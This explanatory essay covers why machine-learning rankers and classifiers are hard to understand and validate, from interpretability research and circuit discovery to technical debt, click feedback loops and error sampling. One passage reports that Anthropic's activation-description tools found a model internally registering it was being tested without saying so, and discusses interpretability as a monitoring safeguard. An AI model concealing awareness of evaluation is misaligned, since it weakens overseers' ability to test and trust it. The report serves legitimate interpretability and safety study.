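Words also change each other's significance. Let $s$ be 1 if an email contains "sarin" and 0 if it doesn't, let $h$ do the same for "homework", and suppose that training has produced the formula

$$\text{score} = 1.6s + 0.1h - 1.5sh$$

The last term is an interaction, which counts only when both words are present. With the threshold still at 1.5, the results are:

| Words in the email | Score | Flagged? |
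|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | No |
| "Homework" only | 0.1 | No |
| "Sarin" only | 1.6 | Yes |
| Both | 0.2 | No |

The engineer can no longer tell from the weight of 1.6 what effect "sarin" has, because that effect almost vanishes alongside "homework". A filter with 10,000 words has $10{,}000 \times 9{,}999 / 2$, or about 50 million, pairs that might interact. Checking each pair for one second would take an engineer about 19 months of nonstop work, and there are about 167 billion groups of three. Most of these combinations probably don't matter, and a computer can search for the ones that do. But a neural network, unlike this formula, doesn't store each interaction as a separate number. Each one arises from many weights that also contribute to other computations.

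The inputs themselves are hard to read too. In an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word or a page, nobody has assigned a meaning to the third number or the fortieth. If the score depends only on the product $q \cdot d$, as in Google's RankEmbed, no position in the list needs to have a meaning. Take a query $q = (1, 0)$ and a page $d = (0.8, 0.6)$, which score 0.8 together. Rotate both by 45 degrees and they become roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.14, 0.99)$. Every number has changed, but the score is still 0.8. The same holds for any rotation $R$:

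$$(Rq) \cdot (Rd) = q \cdot d$$

Training could have produced either version, and both would rank every page identically, so the first number doesn't stand for anything by itself. A direction in the space can still mean something, for instance if medical words all lie towards one side, but researchers have to find such directions by experiment.

### Equally good models with different reasons

Training the same model on the same data can produce different solutions, so engineers cannot work out from the data alone which one a model has learned. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, found this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same image classifier many times, changing only the random numbers that training started from. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy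 varied much more on distorted ones. Classifiers that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also performed similarly to one another on familiar cameras, but differed on a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure do not determine which of many solutions the model will reach. A model may rely on one cue rather than another that would have worked as well simply because its random starting numbers happened to lead training to that cue. An engineer can know everything about the design and the training data and still be unable to deduce which cues a particular copy uses.

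### Dividing up the credit

The most common tools for explaining a trained model are feature attribution methods, which give each input a share of the output. One popular method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output.

In the email with both words, "sarin" adds 1.6 if it arrives first and 0.1 if it arrives after "homework", so its share is 0.85. "Homework" adds 0.1 if it arrives first and subtracts 1.4 if it arrives second, so its share is −0.65. The shares add up to the score of 0.2, but they are a poor guide to what would happen without each word. Deleting "sarin" lowers the score by only 0.1, while deleting "homework" raises it by 1.4, enough for the program to flag the email.

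Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their result covers methods that are complete, meaning the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear, meaning the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients, another widely used method, have both properties. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, using the shares to predict how the output would respond to a change in an input can be no better than random guessing.

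Some attributions may still be accurate, and other kinds of explanation may still work. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the flagged email, that means deleting a word and checking the score again. Engineers can do this with little effort and without understanding the model's weights, but they still have to think of the right change to try.

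### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS can take more than 130 factors into account, but Rudin and her colleagues got similar accuracy from a few rules about age, sex and the number of earlier offences.

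She argues more generally that underspecification can help developers. If many different models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is probably among them, and developers can look for it. This argument is most convincing for data like the defendants', where each input already means something. The words in a search query depend on one another for their meaning, and there may be no short list of rules that handles them well.

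Readable rankers do exist for the stage at which engineers have already turned pages into meaningful signals. *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models* (2020) applies to ranking a kind of model that gives each signal its own curve and adds the results:

$$\text{score} = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

When a model adds up one curve per signal, training sets the shape of each curve, and an engineer can plot it to see how that signal affects the score. Google's weighted sums of logarithms have the same form, with logarithms as the curves. So machine learning does not by itself make a ranking unreadable.

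But a plain sum of curves leaves out interactions between signals, so no choice of curves could reproduce the sarin and homework table. If "sarin" alone scores 1.6 and "homework" alone scores 0.1, an additive model with a baseline of zero has to give an email with both words 1.7. Researchers have added terms for pairs of signals to make such models more accurate, but each added pair gives engineers one more thing to examine. Readability and accuracy don't always conflict, as Rudin's example shows, but they probably do for the part of ranking that depends on understanding language.

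### Tracing a score through a neural ranker

For that part, researchers have started to examine the trained network's components. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) studied MiniLM, a small public ranking model that reads a query and a passage together and computes one relevance score. Like Google's DeepRank, it belongs to the family of models derived from BERT. They focused on its attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's.

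Researchers used pairs of texts that differed in one respect. In one pair, the first text was "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and the second had an extra "Quebec" at the end, which should raise the score for a query about Quebec. They ran the model on both texts, then ran it on the shorter one again while copying in what a single attention head had computed for the longer one. They held the other parts fixed to follow one path at a time. If the score went up, that head had passed on information about the extra word.

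In this way Lu and colleagues found 13 heads that match words in the query with identical or similar words in the passage. Two later heads spread the results for rarer query words across the query, and four heads after those combine everything into a score. The calculation resembles BM25, a formula that search engines used long before they adopted neural networks. BM25 counts how often the query's words occur, gives rare words more weight, gives each repetition less weight than the last, and corrects for the length of the text. When Lu and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 13 matching heads with averages, the mean score of the texts with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4.

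Researchers also found that one direction in MiniLM's table of word embeddings tracks how rare each word is. Moving a word along that direction mostly raised or lowered the scores of texts containing it, as they had predicted, though the trend reversed in places. An engineer might use this direction to adjust scores, much as Google's engineers use the midpoint of a hand-crafted curve. But the test used artificial texts, such as "computer computer computer", and a change that works on them might have side effects on real pages.

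Lu and colleagues checked how much of MiniLM they had explained by building a linear formula from the parts they had identified and comparing its scores with the model's on about 278,000 pairs of queries and texts. The median correlation was 0.84, against 0.46 for ordinary BM25. A correlation of 0.84 means the formula accounts for about 70% of the variation in MiniLM's scores, even though nobody designed the model to work this way.

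The formula did less well at producing good rankings. It reached 88% of MiniLM's ranking quality, but a formula built from random numbers reached about 69%, because each query had only ten texts to rank. BM25 ranked slightly better than MiniLM on this test. Lu and colleagues had left out the layers that process information between the attention steps, so those layers may account for some of the missing 30%.

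*Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (van Marken and Petcu, 2025) repeats an earlier experiment on a different kind of neural ranker and again finds a group of attention heads that register how often a query's words occur.

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, asked whether such findings carry over from one model to another. They compared MiniLM, which has 33 million weights, with two versions of MonoBERT, the larger of which has 340 million. They tested the models on 226 queries with more than 400,000 human relevance judgements, and on six collections outside their training data, including medical and financial texts. The models ranked results about equally well, scoring 0.74, 0.73 and 0.71 on one standard set of queries, where 1 is a perfect order.

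Vast and colleagues measured how much each internal component contributed to the scores, and blocked the flow of information between parts of the input to see how this affected ranking quality. Eight of the ten attention heads that mattered most in MiniLM were among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues had found by a different method. All three models processed the input in similar stages. Early layers compare the query with the text, later layers gather the results at the query's words, and the last few layers pass them to a marker at the start of the input, from which the model computes its score.

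Within those stages, the larger MonoBERT collects rough signals at the marker and refines them there, while MiniLM refines them earlier. MiniLM's score also seems to depend on signs that a text is *irrelevant*. When Vast and colleagues made the marker draw more on itself and less on the query and text, MiniLM's relevance estimate for an unrelated text rose. The correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.14 for the larger MonoBERT. This test used only one query and one text, but they also found attention heads in MiniLM that were more active when a text was irrelevant.

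This looks like underspecification in a working ranker, though the models also differed in size and in how they were trained. The three models do the same job about equally well, but an accurate explanation of one would be partly false of the others, so these studies can't show what happens inside DeepRank. They do make it likely that Google's engineers, who have its weights, could learn a good deal about it with the same methods.

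### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Researchers call the part of a network that does a particular job a "circuit". They want a program that finds the smallest circuit for any job, but complexity theory suggests that no such program can be both fast and always right.

Even explaining a single decision can be hard. In the example with five signals, removing the largest contributions first until the score drops below the threshold gives the smallest change that would have saved X. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) proved that computers can answer this type of question quickly for linear models but that it is NP-complete for neural networks. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and none exists if P is not equal to NP, as most computer scientists believe.

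*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, 2025) studies many versions of the search for circuits, such as finding the smallest circuit that can produce a given output. It proves that many of them are intractable even in simple layered networks. Several remain hard when an approximate answer is acceptable. Trying every combination is infeasible even for MiniLM, whose 144 attention heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible subsets.

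But Lu and colleagues did find a circuit in MiniLM. The theorems concern the worst case. Any fast method must fail on some networks, but those might be contrived ones that training would never produce. Chip designers regularly solve very large instances of problems that are just as hard in theory, because real chips have structure that a search program can exploit. The theorems also show only that finding an explanation with certain guarantees may take too long, not that no explanation exists. Adolfi and colleagues proved that some more modest questions can be answered quickly, and an engineer who wants to repair a bad ranking seldom needs the smallest circuit.

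Practical methods give up some of those guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that statistically estimates which parts of a network are connected. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines, so doubling that number makes it take about four times as long. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), however, pursues automated searches with provable guarantees.

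A more immediate problem is knowing whether a proposed circuit is right. Researchers usually test a circuit by leaving it intact and replacing the activity in the rest of the network with activity from another input, which changes the conditions in which the circuit works. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four search methods had produced for language models. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the usual test gave the better score to the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. A faster search would not help, because the test would still sometimes pick the wrong circuit.

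### Not yet explained, or impossible to explain?

Two of the best-equipped research groups have recently stopped making a full explanation of neural networks their main goal. Jack Lindsey announced the change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) on 3 December. The team had tried for years to understand the networks fully by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret, but this proved difficult, and it now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Both groups study models that their own companies built, so secrecy does not explain the difficulty they describe.

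Neither group has shown that a full explanation is impossible. Lindsey also sees a growing need for partial explanations. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read only a model's output may miss what they are looking for.

One partial method turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a list of numbers from this activity in words, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the numbers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did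 not mention this.

The training procedure rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. Lindsey writes that such tools already support monitoring at Anthropic but are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers were wrong to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, the simple units that make up a network. One piece of his evidence is an old image model. He and his colleagues had once found almost no neurons they could interpret in its last layer, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, they could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them.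 At least in that model, much of the opacity came from design flaws rather than anything inherent in learning.

Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a public language model. He treated each neuron's strong positive and strong negative outputs separately and estimated that about 90% of them had one main function, while 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied, even by its most generous measure.

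He calls his view a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret. Outsiders also don't know whether the techniques work on Google's rankers.

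If Cammarata is right about almost every neuron, an engineer could name the job of each neuron that helped to put one page above another. That would explain much of what the network had learned. But hundreds of neurons might each have contributed a little, like the five signals that flagged X, so even a complete explanation of the ranking might not include a single main reason for it.

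## Why is the whole system harder to understand than its parts?

Even if engineers knew what every neuron in DeepRank does, they would still have to work out how its score combines with the other signals, and how the ranking changes when another team changes one of those signals or when users react to the results. The same difficulties can arise in a system with no neural network, even if each of its formulas fits on one line.

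### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

In programming, technical debt is the extra work a team creates for itself later by saving time now, for instance by leaving code undocumented. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) argued that machine-learning systems build up debt that is hard to find in the code, because the data they learn from also determines what they do.

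One form of this debt is entanglement, which they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a spam filter adds up signals, and two of them, the number of links in a message and the number of websites it links to, are nearly always equal. Training might give each a weight of 0.5. If an engineer removes the second signal and retrains the filter, the weight of the first will rise to about 1. Anyone could read the original 0.5, but it doesn't show how much links count once the second signal is gone.

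Google's ranking score is a sum of separate parts, so the effect of changing one part is easier to isolate while the weights stay fixed. But refitting the weights to data can change several of them at once.

Fixing a bug in one part can also make the whole system worse. Say the program that counts links has a bug that makes it count each one twice. Training has adapted to the bug and settled on 0.2 points per counted link, with a threshold of 1.5. A scam message with five links scores 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 and goes to junk. Then the team that owns the counter fixes the bug. The filter still gives 0.2 points per counted link, so the same message scores 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 and reaches the inbox.

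Sculley and colleagues warned of a similar effect when a system combines several models. Here is an invented case in which three classifiers vote on ten messages:

| | Wrong about (before) | Wrong about (after) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Classifier B | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Classifier C | 5 and 6 | 1 |
| Majority vote | none | 1 |

Suppose a system classifies messages by majority vote among three classifiers, A, B and C. At first, no two classifiers are wrong about the same message, so the majority is always right. An engineer then halves C's errors, but the new C is wrong about a message that A also gets wrong. A and C outvote B on that message, so the system as a whole gets worse. Even an engineer who understood C perfectly could not foresee this without knowing which messages A gets wrong.

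### Users that nobody recorded

An engineer may find another team's spam scores in a log and start using them in a different program. Sculley and colleagues call that program an undeclared consumer, because the team that produces the scores doesn't know about it. Suppose the spam team adds 0.2 to every score and raises its own threshold by 0.2. The spam filter makes the same decisions as before. But if the other program hides accounts that score above 1.5, it now also hides accounts that used to score 1.4, and neither team has an obvious place to look for the cause.

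Forgotten code can be just as harmful. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code in its system behaved unexpectedly.

They were writing from experience and did not count how often such failures happen at Google. They suggested that a company could restrict who reads a model's output, keep using a frozen copy of a signal until engineers have checked the new version, or remove signals one at a time to find the ones that no longer help. All of this takes time, and a frozen copy goes out of date.

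More than a decade later, *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists entanglement, undeclared consumers and hidden feedback loops among the debts of systems that use AI. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the word "debt" because it implies that developers could pay everything off, whereas feedback loops and dependence on data are inherent in applied machine learning. That is probably true of feedback loops, but it is less convincing for undeclared consumers, since a company can largely prevent them by making other teams ask for access.

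### How a ranking confirms itself

Google's Navboost ranks pages higher when people have clicked on them, and people click more on pages that are already near the top.

Two equally good pages about descaling kettles, A and B, are ranked first and second in search results. Position alone leads 30% of searchers to click the first result and 15% to click the second. After 1,000 searches, A has 300 clicks and B has 150. A system that uses clicks to measure quality rates A twice as high as B and keeps it first. After 10,000 searches, A has 3,000 clicks and B has 1,500, so ten times as much data supports the same false rating. If B had started first, the same amount of data would have supported rating B twice as high as A.

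Even a better page may not break the loop. Suppose 40% of searchers would click B if it ranked first. In second place, half as many people notice it, so only 20% click it, still fewer than the 30% who click A. B would have to be more than twice as good as A to overtake it. An engineer could reread the program, whose only rule is "sort by clicks", without finding a bug.

Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop, because a model influences its own future training data. They thought hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world, were harder to deal with. One system might choose the products on a shopping page while another chooses the reviews. If the second system starts choosing better reviews, people click on different products, which changes the first system's training data even though its team has done nothing. The systems can even belong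 to different companies, such as two investment firms whose trading models react to each other's effect on prices. Auerbach's "meganets" are largely made of such loops.

### Correcting for position

Google corrects its early click signal for position. It also avoids simply predicting clicks, because clicks are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to what helps users, according to the notes of Nayak's interview released by the U.S. Department of Justice.

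Google's formula for the correction is not public, but Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, set out a method that other researchers have since built on. It treats a click as the result of two steps:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen at position } k) \times P(\text{click if seen})$$

Engineers then divide each page's clicks by the chance that people saw it. If people see the second result half as often as the first, page B's 150 clicks count as 150 / 0.5 = 300, the same as page A's. The better version of B gets 200 clicks per 1,000 searches, which would count as 400 and move it into first place.

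Engineers can measure this chance by swapping results at random in a small share of searches. If 30% of searchers click page A when it is in first place and 15% click it when it is in second, the position must cause the difference, because the page is the same. The chance is then 15% divided by 30%, or 0.5.

Joachims and colleagues used a working search engine for scientific articles to test a way of correcting clicks for each result's position. For seven days they swapped the top result with a randomly chosen one from the top 21. They estimated that people were about 12% as likely to look at the least visible positions as at the first, so they counted a click there about eight times as much. A ranker trained on three weeks of corrected clicks then beat the search engine's hand-crafted one in a live comparison. In simulations, a ranker trained on uncorrected clicks barely improved with more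 clicks.

Swaps give some users a worse ranking, but without them engineers may be unable to separate a page's quality from the effect of its position. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses a type of model that companies often use for this correction, in which one part estimates a page's relevance and another estimates the effect of its position. Suppose A is always first, B is always second, and B gets half as many clicks. Two explanations fit the clicks perfectly. Either the pages are equally good and people notice the second position half as often, or people notice both positions equally and B is half as good. More clicks on the same ranking won't show which is right. For that, engineers need clicks on the same page, or at least similar pages, in different positions.

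Earlier studies had found that such models got worse when their training clicks came from a better ranker. Hager and colleagues showed that a good ranker introduces no bias if the model describes users' behaviour perfectly. But if the model is slightly wrong and its errors are related to where pages appear, a good ranker can amplify them. Since no model of users is perfect, improving one ranking can make the next one harder to learn.

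The corrections also look less impressive on data from Baidu, a large commercial search engine in China. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) tested them on samples from 1.2 billion search sessions that Baidu released. Position clearly affected what people clicked on, and the standard corrections predicted clicks better, but they did not consistently improve the rankings as judged by experts. The corrections may have failed, or users and experts may want different things.

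Researchers are still working on the problem. Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems*, model how the earlier system ordered the pages instead of estimating how often people see each position. Engineers also use stored clicks to choose between versions of a ranker, but position has affected those clicks too, so engineers can end up choosing the worse version. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) adds a correction for those clicks.

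Correcting for position can't undo changes that a ranking has already caused. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) points out that rankings affect the income of the people who provide the items. Suppose a system's first guess arbitrarily ranks page A above page B. As a result, A's owner earns twice as much as B's and spends the money on clearer photos and instructions. A year later A really is the better page, so even a perfect correction for position would rank it higher.

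### The people inside the algorithm

The system also includes the people who keep adjusting its programs. The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork at a music recommendation company that he calls Whisper. Brad, an engineer there, worked with five colleagues on software that turns a song or an artist into an endless playlist.

Seaver asked Brad how he decided whether the software was working, and Brad said he listened to it. He adjusted the weights of features such as popularity and tempo, entered some songs and listened to the results. If he liked them, he asked a teammate to listen, and then the rest of the team and their product manager. The new version then went to the whole company and to small groups of users. If those users listened less, the product manager could withdraw it.

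Seaver concluded that an algorithm of this kind is a collection of human choices, and that people who want to know why it changes should study those who change it. One of his examples is Google Photos. In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled a picture of him and a friend, both African American, as containing gorillas. A Google manager contacted him within hours, and the label was gone the next day. Google's engineers had reportedly simply blocked the system from labelling most nonhuman primates. Studying only how the image classifier recognises animals would not explain why the label disappeared.

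Seaver's fieldwork is good evidence that there are people to ask, but they may not have the answers. Brad chose the weight for tempo, but he did not choose the order of songs for every listener, and he could hear only a tiny share of the playlists. His reasons may also exist only in his memory. If he lowered a weight because fast songs sounded wrong after a ballad, the code contains the new weight but not his reason for changing it. An engineer who takes over from him then has to guess whether that reason still applies.

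### Facebook's missing map

In April 2022 the technology site Motherboard published parts of a 2021 memo by privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising division. The engineers compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get the ink back into the bottle. They wrote that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it could not confidently promise not to use particular data for a particular purpose. They proposed sending "tens of thousands" of uncontrolled data inputs through one point where Facebook could label the data, according to Computing's *Facebook has no idea what most of its user data is used for*.

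A month before Motherboard's report, two Facebook engineers had testified in a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained millions of Facebook users' data. The Intercept (2022) reported that a court-appointed expert asked them what personal data 55 of Facebook's internal systems stored. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, did not believe that any single person could answer, and said it would take "a significant team effort" to find out. When the expert asked for a diagram, Zarashaw said that Facebook's engineers produced few such documents and that often "the code is its own design document". He added that this had terrified him too when he joined.

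This evidence is about where Facebook kept data and which systems used it, not how it ranked posts. An engineer can know exactly how a feed orders posts without knowing which databases hold a copy of someone's phone number. The evidence is indirectly relevant to ranking because a company that can't trace where its data goes can't be sure which ranking signals depend on a given piece of it.

Both groups of engineers also had reasons to stress the difficulty. The memo was meant to persuade Facebook to invest in a solution, and in the lawsuit Facebook was resisting demands for more data. But the company did not really dispute the main point. Motherboard's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don't Know What They Do With Your Data* reports that Facebook denied the memo showed it was breaking privacy law, and that its spokesperson said of the hearing that "it shouldn't be a surprise" if no single engineer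 could answer every such question.

Facebook's parent company has since built much of the missing map. Meta (2025) describes spending several years listing and labelling millions of data tables, models and other assets, and writing programs to trace how data moves between them. In its example, a Facebook Dating user enters a religion. One set of tools analyses the code to predict where the entry could go. Another takes samples while the code is running and compares what users entered with what the systems recorded. It can match "Buddhist" in a user's entry to the same word in a log. But if a program has turned a list of two religions into the number 2, the tool finds no match, and a person may have to check the connection.

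For learned models, Meta's software reads the settings that engineers used for training. These can show that a score based on religion is one input to the model that ranks possible dates, but not how much the score affects the ranking. Meta's *Scaling privacy infrastructure for GenAI product innovation* (2025) describes the tracing as continuous and covering the company's entire infrastructure, though earlier that year Meta still named wider coverage as a goal. A team with these tools could probably look up much of the answer to the court's question, though perhaps no Meta employee could answer it from memory even now.

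### Can a company understand what no employee does?

Meta's spokesperson had a point, because large organisations generally work this way. Nobody at an aircraft manufacturer knows how to make every part of an airliner, and nobody at a large bank knows every loan. We don't usually conclude that the manufacturer doesn't understand its aircraft. The engineers who design the wing have a written specification of what the engines will do to it, and they know whom to ask if the specification is unclear. A bank employee who needs to know about a loan can open its file.

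Google's ranking system partly works this way too. The interview notes released by the U.S. Department of Justice mention the Knowledge Graph, a store of facts built by a different team from Kim's. If someone searches for the height of Barack Obama's wife, the Knowledge Graph supplies her name and the traditional search system looks for pages about her. Engineers working on traditional search can use the name without knowing how the other team's software found it.

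Decision-makers also rely on other people's knowledge. In 2017, Google shortened Navboost's record of clicks. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that he helped decide on the launch but did not actively work on it. He had not looked closely enough to know whether his team had run several experiments, but said he would be surprised if it hadn't. His decision could still be sound if the experiments were, and somebody at Google could presumably have found the results.

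A company might reasonably be said to understand something if its employees can combine what they know to answer questions about it while the answers are still useful. By this standard, Facebook understood its data storage poorly in 2022. The answers were somewhere in its code, but it needed a new investigation for each question.

Entanglement is a more serious problem, because pooling what everyone knows may not be enough. In the voting example, even if each team described its own classifier's rules completely and accurately, the company might not discover that the new version of C made the vote worse until somebody ran all three classifiers on the same messages. Similarly, a bank may have a good file on every borrower and still not notice that hundreds of them work at the same factory, so their loans could all fail together.

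Aircraft engineers deal with this partly by limiting how parts can affect one another, but they still test the whole aircraft. Search engineers are less able to separate the parts, because a ranking depends on some signals outweighing others. They have to test the signals together, even if each team understands its own signal well.

### Retraining and code written by AI

The results of such tests can also go out of date. Every time Google retrains a model, its weights can change, and a weakness that engineers found in the old version may have disappeared or moved. Nayak said in his interview that Google's machine-learning models have been using less and less data, such as 90 or 60 days' worth. With a shorter record, old mistakes stop affecting the model sooner. But the record probably also contains fewer cases of the same page appearing in different positions, which engineers need to separate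 the effect of a page's quality from that of its position.

Code written by AI could leave a company's employees with less understanding of its systems. Weizenbaum worried about programmers leaving, but if an AI agent writes the code and employees only skim it, no one may ever have understood it. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) extends the idea of technical debt to AI agents that are part of a company's systems. Engineers can usually reproduce a fault in ordinary software, even if it is expensive to fix. But an agent plans, calls other programs and writes notes to its own memory, so the same request may lead to different actions on different days. The paper proposes a way to measure the resulting costs but doesn't report how large they are at real companies.

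AI might also make old code easier to understand. Zarashaw said that the code was its own design document, but nobody could read all of it. An AI system that can search billions of lines and explain where a piece of data goes would make the code far more useful as documentation, as long as engineers can check the explanations against the code itself.

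## Can hundreds of millions of classifications be validated?

Auerbach asked who has the time to validate hundreds of millions of classifications. If he meant checking them one by one, nobody does. An employee who checks one item a minute gets through 120,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours, so 300 million items would take 2,500 working years. A company could hire 2,500 people to do it in a year, but the classifier would have produced another year's worth of classifications by then.

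But a company doesn't need to check every item to find out how often its classifier is wrong. It can pick 10,000 items at random, which one employee can check in about a month. Say that 100 of them turn out to be wrong, an error rate of 1%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.002$$

where $p$ is the error rate in the sample and $n$ is the number of items checked. The true rate is therefore probably between 0.8% and 1.2%.

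This formula doesn't include the total number of items. A random sample can mislead only because of which items happen to be picked, and with 10,000 picks that risk is about the same for 300 million items as for 300 billion. (A stricter formula includes the total, but here it would change the margin by about 0.002%.) The sample has to be random, though. If the employee checks only messages that users complained about, checking more of them won't give the overall error rate.

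### What an average leaves out

An error rate of 1% still means 3 million errors, and the employee has found 100 of them. The company now knows roughly how many people its classifier has treated wrongly, but not who most of them are. That may be enough to decide whether to use the classifier, but it doesn't help somebody whose account it has blocked by mistake.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. If a failure affects a share $p$ of all items, the chance that $n$ random checks miss it completely is $(1-p)^n$. To bring that chance down to 5%, the company needs about

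$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

checks, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a failure that affects one item in a million, that means 3 million checks, or 25 working years. The sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including a single case. Yet among 300 million people the failure would affect about 300, and if it consists of flagging them as terrorists, "one in a million" isn't much comfort.

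Engineers can find failures with fewer checks if they have some idea where to look. Perhaps all 300 failures are among 30,000 people with an unusual kind of record, such as two people's files merged into one. The failure rate within that group is 1 in 100, so checking 300 of its records takes five hours and gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Targeted sampling like this depends on somebody guessing the right group. A test on photographs of Black people might have caught Google Photos' "gorillas" label before Jacky Alciné did, but somebody at Google would have had to think of running it.

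For Auerbach's terrorist classifier, a plain random sample would be nearly useless. If the classifier flags 3,000 people out of 300 million, a random sample of 10,000 will probably include none of them. An employee could instead check all 3,000 flags in 50 hours, at a minute each. This would measure the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Measuring its recall, the share of terrorists it flags, would also require finding the ones it missed among the other 299,997,000 people.

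Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used targeted sampling to check an AI model that had sorted 98,020 claims into five categories by how well a source supported them. Only 1.4% of the claims were in the smallest category, so a random sample of 100 would have included one or two of them. The researchers instead checked 20 claims from each category and weighted the results by category size, which gave an overall accuracy of 95.6%. That figure depends mostly on the largest category, which held 85% of the claims. The check found one mistake among the 20 claims sampled from it, which is compatible with a true error rate of anything from almost zero to about 25%.

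An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If one message in a thousand is in Maltese, a random sample of 10,000 messages contains about ten Maltese ones. If a spam filter gets 20% of Maltese messages wrong, those errors add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate, a tenth of the margin of error. To measure each of the 24 official languages of the European Union as precisely as the whole, a company needs 240,000 checks, which take two working years. Separate figures for ten kinds of rule violation in each language would take 20 working years. Google or Meta can afford this, but some of the groups may not contain 10,000 messages.

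### When the checkers are wrong

So far the employee has never made a mistake. Suppose instead that the employee misjudges 2% of items, and that the classifier is really wrong about 1%. The employee will then report an error on nearly all of the items that the classifier got wrong, and also on 2% of those it got right:

$$0.01 \times 0.98 + 0.99 \times 0.02 \approx 0.03$$

The measured error rate is three times the true one, and a larger sample would only estimate that inflated rate more precisely. As the classifier improves, the checker's mistakes make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

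Often a classification has no clear right answer to check it against. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used a language model to grade health advice against criteria that physicians had written. On 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded, the model's agreement with the physicians was 0.71, where 1 is perfect, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.68. If experts disagree this much about whether an answer meets a written criterion, an error rate based on their judgements can't be very exact.

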